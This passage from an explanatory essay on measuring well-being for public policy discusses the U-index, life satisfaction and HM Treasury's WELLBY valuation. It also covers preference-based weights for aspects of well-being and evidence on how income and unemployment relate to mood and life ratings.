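| Childcare | 3.86 | 4.19 | 19.9% |
| Working | 3.62 | 4.45 | 21.1% |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 4.09 | 28.7% (morning), 20.9% (evening) |

The U-index is simple because it ignores how strong feelings are. Prayer scores higher than television for pleasant feelings but slightly worse on the U-index, which doesn't count how intense joy is. If a drug reduced ten minutes of pain from 7 to 3, the integral would fall from 70 to 30, but the U-index wouldn't change as long as pain was still the strongest feeling. The U-index is useful for identifying who is often miserable and when, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the drug should use the integral.

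### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman later doubted that people want happiness in this sense. Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* (2018) quotes him as saying, "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives." He had found that time with friends was very good for people's mood, yet people with long-term goals don't necessarily make it a priority.

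He explained his reasons in an interview in 2022. At first he had thought that experience was real and that people's evaluations of their lives were just biased judgements. But he had come to think that when people make long-term decisions, they anticipate how they will remember the outcome, and they want their life to make a good story. High life satisfaction goes mostly with conventional success, which is also a goal that many people set themselves. His theory of well-being didn't match what people wanted for themselves, and he found that very awkward. He did not adopt life satisfaction instead, but said that he was baffled and had moved on to other things.

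This needn't trouble a hedonist, because people can want things that aren't good for them. It is a bigger problem for anyone who defends measures of experience by saying they capture what people really want. But Kahneman's earlier work suggests that people may pursue good memories because they can learn only from memories, not because they care less about the experience.

Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, made a related objection at the interview. He said people are bad at predicting how they will feel, so their goals may not be the best standard for deciding what to measure. He also questioned whether most people want what Kahneman said they want. When he and his colleagues asked a few hundred students at his university to choose, 60% preferred high life satisfaction and 40% preferred to be happy from day to day. Students at one university don't represent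 everyone, but the split is a reason to doubt that all people have the same preference.

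## The case for life satisfaction as the measure of benefit

Several economists, among them Richard Layard, Paul Frijters and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, have adopted life satisfaction as the measure of benefit, though Kahneman did not. They think governments should judge policies mainly by how they affect people's ratings of their own lives.

Their main argument is that these ratings let people decide for themselves what matters. The anxious novelist, for example, can still rate their life 9 out of 10 if the book is what they care about. The philosopher Michael Plant's *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025) quotes Layard and his co-authors, who call life satisfaction "democratic" because it allows people to judge their lives by "what they consider important to themselves".

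Like ratings, choices let people set their own standard. But people give ratings after the event, which is an advantage, and ratings can also reflect changes that people did not choose, such as a bereavement or a new motorway.

The other big attraction is that one question covers every part of life. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), written for British officials who assess spending proposals, includes estimates for many kinds of change. Becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, on top of the effect of losing income. Moving from moderate to mild loneliness is associated with a rise of about 0.7 points, though it is less clear that the change in loneliness causes the rise. A ministry can use such figures to compare a job scheme with a befriending scheme without deciding how much friendship matters relative to work.

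The question is also easy to answer. Plant reports that 96% to 99% of respondents in Canadian surveys answered it. Getting people to take the survey is harder. Benjamin and colleagues give a response rate of 17% for the British well-being survey in early 2023, and the people who don't respond may be less satisfied than those who do.

### Predicting who leaves

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tests whether people's satisfaction ratings predict what they do, to address the suspicion that people just make up a number like "7 out of 10" on the spot. It uses surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia that return to the same people every year, with about 700,000 observations in all. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, and the study checked whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs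 or gone into hospital by the following year.

The lower people rated their job, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was roughly linear. The same person was also more likely to change jobs after a year in which they had rated their job lower than usual, so the result can't just be due to gloomy people who give low ratings and also change jobs often.

Kaiser and Oswald also compared the single rating with a set of facts about each person, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The table shows the share of variation in each outcome that a statistical model accounted for (adjusted R²), first using the rating and then the facts.

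| Outcome by the next year | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved home | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separated from partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changed job | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Went into hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The rating predicted better than the facts in 9 of the 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. Both models also accounted for stable differences between people, so the figures overstate what either the rating or the facts could predict alone. Still, it is impressive that one number can predict as well as a dozen facts about someone's circumstances.

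These ratings were of a job or a partner, not of life as a whole, but there is some evidence that overall ratings predict behaviour too. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* mentions research from 2001 in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

A more basic limit of this kind of test is that it uses choices to check ratings. Someone who rates their job 3 out of 10 but stays for twenty years counts as evidence against the ratings, although they may be staying because they fear change. The results are good evidence that ratings contain real information, but they can't show that ratings are a better guide than choices when the two conflict.

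### From a rating to a price

Governments usually want to compare benefits with costs in money. *Well-being valuation* puts a monetary value on a good, such as a nearby park, by working out what loss of income would cancel the gain in life satisfaction from having it.

The analyst first uses survey data to estimate an equation:

satisfaction = a + b ln(Y) + c (for people who have the park)

Here Y is income, b is the effect of income and c is the effect of the park. The logarithm means that a given percentage rise in income adds the same amount of satisfaction at any income, so an extra £1,000 adds more for a poor person than for a rich one.

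Someone without the park has a satisfaction of a + b ln(Y). If they got the park but lost an amount V of income, they would have a + b ln(Y − V) + c. The park is worth the V that makes these equal:

b ln(Y − V) + c = b ln(Y)

ln((Y − V)/Y) = −c/b

V = Y(1 − exp(−c/b))

As an invented example, suppose income is £30,000, the park adds 0.1 points (c = 0.1) and b is 0.5. Then V = 30,000 × (1 − exp(−0.2)), or about £5,440 a year. If b is 1.0 instead, V is only about £2,855. The park adds the same 0.1 points in both cases, but its monetary value nearly halves because income now has a larger effect on life satisfaction, so a smaller loss of income is enough to cancel the benefit.

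The values therefore depend on b, which is hard to estimate. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, which would make income look more important than it is. Errors in reported earnings make it look less important, and so does the fact that better-paid jobs often come with longer hours. HM Treasury warns that values are "very sensitive" to the effect of income.

Researchers can better estimate the causal effect of income by studying lottery winners, because chance decides who wins. But people who play may differ from people who don't, and a windfall may not affect someone in the same way as a higher salary. People also compare incomes. If a pay rise makes a worker's neighbours less satisfied, b will be smaller for a whole town that gets richer than for one worker who does. Even with a perfect estimate of b, the price could differ from what people would choose to pay, since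 they give money more weight in choices than in predictions of their own happiness.

The effect of the park is also uncertain. People who live near parks may be healthier or have better housing, and unless the analyst allows for this, c will be too high. A careful estimate of b from lottery wins doesn't correct this error if c comes from a simple comparison of neighbourhoods.

Large effects raise a further difficulty. V is always less than Y, because no one can give up more than their whole income. The compensation for losing the good, derived in the same way, is Y(exp(c/b) − 1), which has no upper limit. With c = 1 and b = 0.5, a person on £30,000 would give up about £25,900 a year to gain the good but would need about £191,700 a year to make up for losing it. Some gap is reasonable, but one this large comes mostly from the shape of the logarithm, and few surveys include anyone whose income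 has changed by that much.

Well-being valuation has an advantage over asking people what they would pay. People who rate their lives in a survey don't know that anyone will use their answers to value a park, so they have no reason to exaggerate. But the method works badly for small or occasional benefits, such as a trip to the cinema or a slightly safer road, because they won't show up in how someone rates their life. It also works badly for things people value without using them, such as a wilderness they never visit.

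### The WELLBY in British appraisal

Estimating a separate price for every good is laborious, so HM Treasury recommends a single price for a WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The price is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person in each year.

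The lower figure comes from health policy. British officials already valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health, at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and HM Treasury assumed that a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead. A QALY is then worth 7 points of life satisfaction for a year, so a WELLBY is worth £70,158 / 7, or about £10,000.

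The assumption about the bottom of the scale is uncertain. A small British study had estimated that people are indifferent between living and dying at about 2, and using that figure would raise the price to about £11,700. HM Treasury thought 2 was probably too high, partly because many more people give such low ratings than take their own lives.

The upper figure comes from the income equation. For small benefits, V is roughly Y × c/b, so a full point made up of many small gains is worth Y/b. With average earnings of £30,673 and b = 1.96, this gives about £15,600. It would give about £30,700 if b were 1.0 and about £61,300 if b were 0.5. The official range is narrow only because two particular calculations gave fairly similar answers, so it doesn't reflect how uncertain the effect of income is.

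The monetary value of a WELLBY also relies partly on people's stated choices, even though the points themselves come from their ratings. The lower estimate is based on the official value of a QALY, which goes back to surveys of what people say they would pay to reduce risks to their lives.

HM Treasury uses the same price per WELLBY for rich and poor people, for fairness. The formula for V would instead make the park worth twice as much to someone with twice the income. Analysts don't need to price WELLBYs if they are only ranking programmes with the same aim. In one invented case, a support programme costs £2,000 per patient and produces 0.63 WELLBYs, while another costs £550 and produces 0.55. The second is much better value, at £1,000 per WELLBY compared with about £3,200. But this comparison doesn't show whether either programme is worth paying for.

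Life satisfaction ratings and stated choices have produced different values for the harm of flooding. Researchers working for Anglian Water, a water company, matched life satisfaction data with records of floods. They used the WELLBY to value the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property. Surveys that asked customers about reducing the risk of such a flood produced a value of £101,500. HM Treasury suggests that the figures differ because the first reflects floods that people had lived through and the second a hypothetical risk. That would favor the ratings if customers underestimate how bad a flood is. But the researchers accepted that they might have missed other differences between flooded homes and the rest, which could make the higher figure partly wrong.

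The UK government's *Green Book* (February 2026), its main guide to assessing spending proposals, still includes well-being valuation and the WELLBY. But analysts are to start from market prices. Where those are missing or misleading, they can use studies of what people do, surveys of what they would pay, or well-being valuation. Officials also have to consider benefits that no one can price. Life satisfaction therefore has a much smaller role than Layard and Frijters want, since they would make well-being the goal of government.

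The Scottish Government has also used the WELLBY to value moving people from unemployment into work, and the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes the method for an international audience.

### Can people sum up their lives?

The philosopher Daniel Haybron doubts that a rating of one's whole life means much. In passages that Plant quotes, he argues that most people have no settled view of how to add up things as different as a happy marriage and a stalled career, so the total is bound to be largely arbitrary. Many people may hardly ever think about their life as a whole until an interviewer asks about it. If so, they are forming their judgement on the spot.

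Plant replies that this misses the appeal of life satisfaction, which is that people may weigh up their lives however they like. That is a fair defense of the theory that well-being consists in satisfaction with one's life. It is less help to a government, because people who weigh things differently from one day to the next can change their ratings when their lives haven't changed. Averaging over thousands of people removes random changes, but not a change in standards that many people share.

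Kaiser and Oswald's results are a better reply, since arbitrary satisfaction scores wouldn't predict who leaves a job. But the reply is stronger for job satisfaction than for life satisfaction, because a job is easier to sum up than a life.

Haybron's other objection is that being satisfied with one's life means thinking it is good enough, which is not the same as thinking it is good. Someone could believe their life is going badly and still be satisfied, because it could be worse. The Cantril ladder partly avoids this problem, since respondents compare their lives with the best and worst possible lives for them. But a person who has never had much may have a modest idea of the best possible life. People also differ in how they use the scale.

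Life satisfaction ratings stay low after some misfortunes, which would rarely happen if people simply lowered their standards to fit their circumstances. According to HM Treasury, unemployed people's ratings stay low for as long as they are out of work, and people don't seem to get used to noise. Ratings do recover after some other changes, such as starting regular medical treatment. It is then hard to know whether people's lives have improved again or they have come to expect less, because either would produce the same rating.

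Plant has his own objections to the theory that well-being consists in life satisfaction. He argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) that this is a kind of desire theory, on which only desires about one's life as a whole count. This gives the theory an answer to Parfit's case of the craving drug, because addicts may not want a life of addiction.

Plant objects that people could then change how well off they are just by changing their minds. Suppose you decide one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England, which you aren't. The theory implies that your well-being has fallen from the highest possible level to the lowest, although nothing else in your life has changed. Defenders could require people to judge by sensible standards, but then people would no longer have the final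 say on how well off they are.

This is a strong objection to the theory, but it gives little reason to distrust the surveys, because few people change their minds like that. Plant thinks life satisfaction data are useful, though not the ideal measure. Economists who treat ratings only as evidence of well-being can agree with him, but they have to give up the strongest version of the "democratic" argument, because people's ratings could then be wrong.

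Plant's remaining objection matters more in practice. Babies and dogs can't judge their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that nothing is good or bad for them, which is absurd. Similarly, if a policy spares babies pain, their parents' life satisfaction may rise, but surveys of adults don't measure the benefit to the babies themselves. HM Treasury points analysts to separate well-being measures for older children, some for children as young as eight. But its price per WELLBY applies only to life satisfaction, and it recommends no standard way to put a price on changes in mood.

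## Weighting many aspects of well-being by what people prefer

A ministry that wants to count changes in both mood and life satisfaction has to decide how much weight to give each. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; final journal version 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues propose basing the weights on people's own preferences. They treat happiness and life satisfaction as two of many aspects of well-being, along with health, freedom and family, and use surveys to measure how much of each aspect a person has.

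This approach is a compromise that uses people's choices to set the weight of each aspect of well-being and their ratings to measure its level.

### From prices to weights

Economists combine very different goods into one measure of a person's consumption by multiplying the quantity of each good by its price in a base year and adding up the results. Prices work as weights because people keep buying a good until another dollar spent on it benefits them no more than a dollar spent on anything else. If coffee costs twice as much as tea, one more cup of coffee must be worth about twice as much to someone who buys both.

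Friendship has no price, so its weight has to come from somewhere else. In the theory behind the index, a person's utility depends on the levels w₁ to w_J of *fundamental aspects*, which are the things people ultimately care about. Goods matter only through them. Heating, for example, matters because it affects comfort and health. For small changes, the change in utility is roughly

Δu ≈ M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + … + M_JΔw_J

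Here Δw is the change in the rating of an aspect and M is its marginal utility.

Suppose a woman takes a job she enjoys in another city. Her happiness rises by 6 points, but her family's well-being falls by 5. If she weights a point of family well-being at 1.0 and a point of happiness at 0.7, the index changes by −5 + (0.7 × 6) = −0.8, so by her own priorities she is slightly worse off, even though she is happier.

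Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both would turn −0.8 into −1.6 and she would still be worse off. So the index can compare one person's situation at two times, but the size of the number means nothing until someone fixes a unit.

### The 2011 survey

Benjamin and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of well-being from works of philosophy, psychology and economics, from existing surveys and from their own discussions. They tried to break broad goods into parts. For example, they divided religion into 15 aspects that many non-religious people also value, such as having people around who share one's beliefs.

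In December 2011 the researchers asked Americans to make 30 imaginary decisions each. In one, Option 1 might be rated "much higher" on health for the next four years and Option 2 "somewhat higher" on sleep, with everything else about equal. A computer picked two, three, four or six aspects at random and varied the size of the differences, which let the researchers separate the effect of each aspect on people's answers. The main results come from the 4,608 respondents who took at least eight minutes.

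The table gives the estimated weights. A weight of 0.46 means that if an aspect goes from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other, the average answer moves by 46% of the distance between "much prefer Option 1" and "much prefer Option 2". The ranks cover the 108 aspects that appeared in both personal decisions and votes on national policy.

| Aspect | Weight in personal decisions (rank) | Weight in policy votes (rank) |
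|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 (1) | 0.33 (3) |
| Happiness of your family | 0.43 (2) | 0.24 (21) |
| Your health | 0.42 (3) | 0.29 (6) |
| Being a good, moral person | 0.40 (4) | 0.35 (2) |
| Your financial security | 0.34 (6) | 0.28 (8) |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 (11) | 0.18 (53) |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 (39) | 0.23 (24) |
| Not feeling anxious | 0.13 (92) | 0.09 (94) |
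| Your place on the ladder of life | 0.09 (103) | 0.04 (102) |

Life satisfaction gets about three-quarters as much weight as health, and feeling happy gets about 60% as much as a happy family. Both matter to people, but a survey that measured only these two would leave out several things people care about at least as much.

The ladder got less than a third of the weight of the life satisfaction question, though both ask people to judge their whole lives. Benjamin and colleagues had expected the ladder to rank high, and suggest that respondents may have read it as a question about their position relative to others, which would fit the evidence that ladders make people think about status. The gap also means that the weights can depend heavily on wording.

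In the policy votes, where aspects applied to everyone in the country, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest weight, at 0.39. The total size of the economy had a weight of only 0.12. Groups disagreed more about policy than about their own lives. Across pairs of groups, such as men and women, the personal weights correlated at 0.86 or more, but in the policy votes the correlation between liberals and conservatives was 0.60. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first for liberals and 113th for conservatives. Some of the drop in correlation is due to noisier estimates, because each person voted on only five of these policies. But noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 112 places, and anyone building an official index that included public goods would have to side with one group or use different weights for different people.

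### The 2022 survey

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, replaced phrases like "slightly higher" with numbers. They asked American online workers to rate each aspect of well-being over the past year from 0 to 100. Then they offered choices that started from those ratings, such as raising one aspect from 58 to 62 or another from 68 to 73. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points, and in about half the questions both options made things worse.

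The number of participants differs between versions of the study. The May 2025 abstract gives 3,358 respondents and over a million choices, but the main estimates already came from the 896 people who had answered questions about all 126 aspects. In the latest version, Benjamin and colleagues count only these 896 people, who made more than half a million choices, or about 640 each.

For each option, the method multiplies the marginal utility of the aspect by the number of points on offer. It assumes that people pick the option with the larger product, apart from some random error. More exactly, the probability of choosing to improve aspect j over aspect k is

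Φ[(ln M_j − ln M_k + ln(Δw_j / Δw_k)) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how erratic the person's answers are. Suppose a point of family happiness is worth three points of sleep to someone. Offered 2 points of family happiness or 6 of sleep, they are equally likely to choose either. If the offer rises to 4 points of family happiness and σ is 1, they choose it about 76% of the time.

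Aspects concerning family ranked far ahead of the others. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2024) list the top ten aspects in conference slides, and none is about the respondent alone. The first five are the health of one's children, the health of one's partner, the health of one's parents and siblings, the most important people in one's life still being alive, and one's children being able to live happy lives. The other five are one's ability to protect loved ones and four descriptions of the family's well-being or happiness.

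Benjamin and colleagues estimate that parents value a point of their children's health as much as 67 points of an average aspect. The figure is about 2 for life satisfaction and between 1.6 and 2 for the other standard well-being questions. Financial security and health also rank high, and status ranks near the bottom. The ranking hardly changes if the researchers measure each aspect in standard deviations instead of points.

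The figure of 67 is less reliable than the ranking. No question involved a trade of more than 8 points of one aspect for 1 point of another, so the estimate relies on chains of comparisons and on the statistical model. Some parents may refuse to trade their children's health for anything, and no finite weight would describe their preferences.

Ocean (2016) found instead that people valued life satisfaction more than any other aspect throughout life, and that they overestimate how much others value happiness. Different lists of aspects or different wording could explain the conflict. Life satisfaction's exact rank is less certain than the general finding that people also value other things.

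### How much people differ

A person's age, sex or income does little to predict how they weight different aspects of well-being. In the 2022 survey, the only clear difference between men and women was that women cared more about not feeling anxious. Older people gave more weight to their physical health. Income and education made no systematic difference. Parents and people with partners cared more about several aspects related to family.

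People within these groups differ a great deal in their weights. Even for the standard well-being questions, where people agree unusually closely, a person one standard deviation above the typical weight values a point 1.8 to 2.6 times as much as the typical person does. For example, if the typical weight is 2 and the factor is 2, about a third of people have a weight below 1 or above 4.

This is a problem for a government that wants to use a single set of weights. Average weights would be wrong for many people, and separate weights for men and women or for rich and poor would barely help. In their 2012 paper, Benjamin and colleagues pooled all their respondents but advised governments not to. Estimating weights for each person avoids the problem, but few people would answer 640 questions.

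The weight people give an aspect also depends on how much of it they already have. For many aspects, people with low ratings value another point more than people with high ratings do, as one would expect if they are short of it. For other aspects, they value it about the same or less, perhaps because the people who care most about something work hardest to get it. A low rating for excitement may therefore reflect a preference for a quiet life, while a low rating for health more often means that the person can't get what they want.

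### Counting the same thing twice

Some aspects of well-being overlap. A family's happiness, for example, is part of how well the family is doing overall. If an index includes both, a happier family raises it twice.

Benjamin and colleagues propose a test for whether two aspects of well-being overlap. Researchers would estimate how much people value a one-point rise in each aspect separately, then how much they value both rises together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a point of life satisfaction is worth 0.8 points of health, a point of feeling that one's activities are worthwhile is worth 0.7, and the two together are worth 1.1. The separate values add up to 1.5, so 0.4 of that is overlap, and the index should not include both questions unchanged. The test only works if respondents interpret the combined change as intended, and in 2012 the researchers had not yet developed wording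 to ensure this.

The 2025 study points out that overlap doesn't make the individual weights wrong. A shopper can put a value on a bag of bananas and oranges even if another bag also contains oranges. This is a good defense of the rankings but not of the index, because adding up the bags still counts some oranges twice.

Overlap also affects how to interpret the low weight on life satisfaction. Respondents had to imagine their satisfaction rising while their health, family, finances and everything else stayed the same. That removes most of the usual reasons for being more satisfied, and with them most of the value of a higher rating. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the instruction is harder to follow for broad aspects like this one. Supporters of life satisfaction can therefore agree that people care more about their children's health than about their own satisfaction, but reply that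 a parent's rating already falls when a child is ill.

Whether that reply works depends on how far ratings fall. If a child's illness matters to a parent far more than a dull job but lowers their life satisfaction by the same amount, the rating doesn't reflect how much each matters to the parent. Comparing the weights with changes in life satisfaction after such events would be a better test than the rankings.

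### Imaginary choices

No one in either survey received the health or happiness they chose. In the 2012 paper, Benjamin and colleagues call the assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong", but they still prefer it to letting experts pick the weights. Their 2025 study cites an experiment in which hypothetical questions exaggerated how much people would pay for a beef steak, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. The index needs only the second kind of comparison. But people buy steaks often and know what they are like, while they have little such experience with a four-point increase in their sense of purpose in life.

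A more specific worry is that people give answers that make them look good. To measure this, the researchers asked respondents whether someone would play down wanting each aspect because it "might make them look bad". These scores account for only 15% of the variation in the (logarithmic) weights, and removing their influence barely changes the ranking (rank correlation 0.94). But the effect is large at the extremes, where the scores predict a weight about 15 times higher for an aspect like children's health than for one like earning more than one's neighbors.

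Some of that gap is surely real, since people approve of caring about children partly because most parents do care about them. Removing the whole gap would overcorrect, so the latest version of the study gives a range, from taking answers at face value to correcting too much. A range is the right way to present such weights, but an index needs a single number for each, and the choice of number could decide whether a change counts as an improvement.

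The researchers also checked the weights against answers to simpler questions, such as how much respondents would give up to get more of an aspect. The correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.93. This makes it unlikely that the weights are an artifact of the complicated choice task, but the check only compares one set of survey answers with another. The 2025 study leaves tests against real choices to future work.

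### Large changes

The formula treats every point of an aspect as equally valuable, which is reasonable for a change of a few points but not for one of fifty. Suppose someone gives health and friendship equal weight, then gains 40 points of friendship but loses 35 of health. With those weights, the index rises by 5. But a point of health is likely to matter more when health is worse, and a point of friendship less when friends are plentiful, so the person may well be worse off.

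Benjamin and colleagues show that if preferences have this normal shape, with people caring more about whatever they are running short of, the index is biased upward. A fall in the index therefore still means that the person is worse off, however large the change. A rise is inconclusive, but a second survey can sometimes settle the question. If the old situation also ranks lower under the weights the person has after the change, the change was an improvement. Benjamin and colleagues therefore want governments to estimate the weights regularly, as governments already do with prices.

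This is a good solution for national statistics, where averages move slowly. It is less useful for bereavement, disability or a long spell in prison, where the changes are large from the start. Some aspects can hardly change by a small amount. One is whether the people who have mattered most to the respondent are still alive, and it is hard to know what respondents imagined when its rating went up or down by three points.

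### Whose good is the index measuring?

Being a good, moral person ranked fourth in the 2011 survey, while social status and power over other people had negative weights. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have, because there is plenty of evidence that people pursue status. The researchers don't see this as a clear disadvantage. People who answer after reflection may leave out urges they would rather not act on, and some economists think these reflective preferences are a better guide to welfare than the ones that drive behavior.

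That deals with the difference between ideals and urges, but not with Hausman's point that people can prefer what is worse for themselves. The woman who gives her brother a kidney may fully endorse her choice on reflection. An index built from her preferences could record the donation as a gain to her because it helped her brother and made her a better person by her own standards.

The 2022 survey tried to limit this for aspects such as clean air or fair courts. Its instructions, reproduced in *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), ask people to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two planets that differ only in the aspect in question. Both planets will exist whatever they choose, so the choice can't help or harm the strangers who live there. This is a clever way to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for the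 world. But because the instructions told people to set strangers aside, the survey's low weights on public goods are weak evidence that people care little about strangers.

The welfare of loved ones remains in the index and dominates the results. That may be fine for one person's index, since a child's illness is usually a disaster for the parents too, but it leads to double counting when a government adds up everyone's indices. Improving a child's health raises the child's index and both parents' indices. The same treatment for an orphan raises only one index, so a government comparing totals would favor treating children with parents. It could avoid this by leaving other people's welfare out of each index, but it would then ignore the aspects that people say they value most.

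Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine different people's indices is an open problem. One of their suggestions is to include money among the aspects and express each person's gain in dollars, which brings the index close to equivalent income. But a dollar tends to matter less to rich people, so their gains would come out larger. Measuring gains in time would reduce that bias, though it would give more weight to people with time to spare. Any version must also correct for differences in how people use rating scales.

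### From surveys to official statistics

In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2015), the researchers doubted that the happiness questions governments ask, or any small number of questions from the academic literature, could measure well-being adequately. The 2025 study still leaves turning the weights into practical indices to future research. AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy*, a press release about the study, says only that the approach could help governments and hospitals. No results from a pilot with a government agency appear to have been published, so there is no evidence yet on whether such an index would change officials' decisions or improve them.

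Benjamin and colleagues suggest that an agency could measure the full list of aspects every few years and use a shorter list in between, chosen to predict the full index as closely as possible. The weights in the short version would differ from people's marginal utilities, because each question would also stand in for aspects left out. Life satisfaction, for example, might get a large weight if it tends to rise and fall with health, money and family life, even though people give it a modest weight when everything else stays the same.

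## Where life satisfaction and daily mood disagree

Life satisfaction can stand in for other aspects of well-being only if it rises and falls with them, and it doesn't always follow people's moods. Income, education and having a job matter more to how people rate their lives than to how they feel from day to day. Pain and time spent alone matter relatively more to their feelings. A government may therefore reach different conclusions depending on which measure it uses.

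### Income

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during "a lot of the day yesterday".

Ladder scores kept rising with income. They were 0.23 points higher for people with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 than for those on $60,000 to $90,000, and another 0.23 points higher for those above $120,000. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000. The share of people reporting positive feelings differed by about a third of a percentage point between the top two groups, which could be due to chance.

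Other circumstances also rank differently on the two measures. In the table, 1 stands for the difference between people with household incomes above and below $4,000 a month, a roughly fourfold gap in income.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings yesterday | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Caring for an adult | −0.49 | −0.25 |
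| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Yesterday spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

Income matters somewhat more than a headache for ladder scores, but a headache matters more than four times as much as income for positive feelings. Timing explains part of this contrast, because the survey measured headaches and feelings for the same day, and one bad day is weak evidence of how a whole life is going. Timing can't explain the result for college degrees, which go with higher ladder scores but make almost no difference to positive feelings.

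Killingsworth found no sign of the famous $75,000 plateau in his smartphone data. Average mood rose just as steeply with the logarithm of income above $80,000 as below it. On this pattern, mood differs as much between households on $20,000 and $60,000 as between households on $60,000 and $180,000.

The earlier plateau came partly from the yes-or-no questions. Suppose three people earn $100,000 and have usual moods of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100, while three others earn $200,000 and have moods of 40, 67 and 83. The richer group is slightly happier on average. But if everyone above 50 says they were happy yesterday, two out of three people in each group say so, and the survey shows no difference. Killingsworth reports that in the studies that found a plateau, even among the poorest people, over 70% of answers were at the top of the scale for positive feelings. In his own data, only 5.5% of answers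 were at the top.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) reports their results separately for the less happy and the happier people within each income band. At the 15th percentile of happiness, mood improved with income up to $100,000 and then levelled off, with a slope of 1.90 below that income and 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed (1.33 below and 1.21 above). At the 85th percentile, mood rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

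Happiness does plateau as income rises, but only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the unhappiness that remains at high incomes has causes money can't remove, such as bereavement or clinical depression. The Gallup questions picked up this plateau because they could separate unhappy people from everyone else but not happy people from very happy ones, so in effect they measured unhappiness.

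Income has a small effect on mood. Median mood differs by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In Killingsworth's original analysis, income correlated at 0.09 with average mood and at 0.17 with life satisfaction, which he measured on a similar scale. Richer people therefore tend to do better on both measures, but income is more strongly related to life satisfaction.

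Even the effect on mood is somewhat uncertain, because Killingsworth's participants were not a representative sample. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* (2022) cites studies of American time-use diaries and a German panel that found no link between income and daily happiness. The newer evidence on the very rich covers only life satisfaction. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports a follow-up by Killingsworth in which people worth millions or billions rated their lives between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000.

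### Unemployment

The two measures disagree much more sharply about unemployment. In *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009; journal version 2010), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues used the day reconstruction method with 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. On average, the employed rated their lives 7.1 out of 10 and the unemployed 4.6. Yet the two groups' days were about equally pleasant. *Net affect*, a person's average rating of positive feelings minus their average rating of negative ones, was 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed.

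The explanation is how people spend their time. These averages are weighted by time, so unemployment can change them by changing how people feel during each activity or how long they spend on it.

Unemployed people felt worse during most activities. While watching television, for example, their net affect was 4.39, compared with 5.27 for the employed. Knabe and colleagues calculated that if the employed kept their schedules but felt as the unemployed did during each shared activity, their average net affect would fall from 4.23 to 3.78. They call this drop the *saddening effect*.

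However, the unemployed avoided work, which had the lowest net affect of any activity among the employed, at 2.72. Employed people worked for almost six hours a day on average, including days off. Unemployed people spent much of that time on more pleasant activities, such as socializing, which took up an hour and 42 minutes of their day, compared with 53 minutes for the employed. Looking for a job was very unpleasant, at 0.83, but took only 34 minutes a day on average. This difference in how the two groups spent their time, the *time-composition effect*, added 0.46 points, enough to cancel the saddening effect.

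The Sunday results fit this explanation, because most employed people also have free time that day. Their net affect was 5.58 on Sundays, compared with 4.68 for the unemployed. On weekdays, the unemployed scored slightly higher. But only 120 people described a Sunday, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for income, health and other factors.

When people instead rated their satisfaction with each episode, the better use of time offset only about a quarter of the saddening effect. The unemployed averaged 7.04 out of 10 and the employed 7.23, a difference that could be due to chance. The unemployed therefore seem to have had days about as pleasant as those of the employed, though the two effects may not always cancel.

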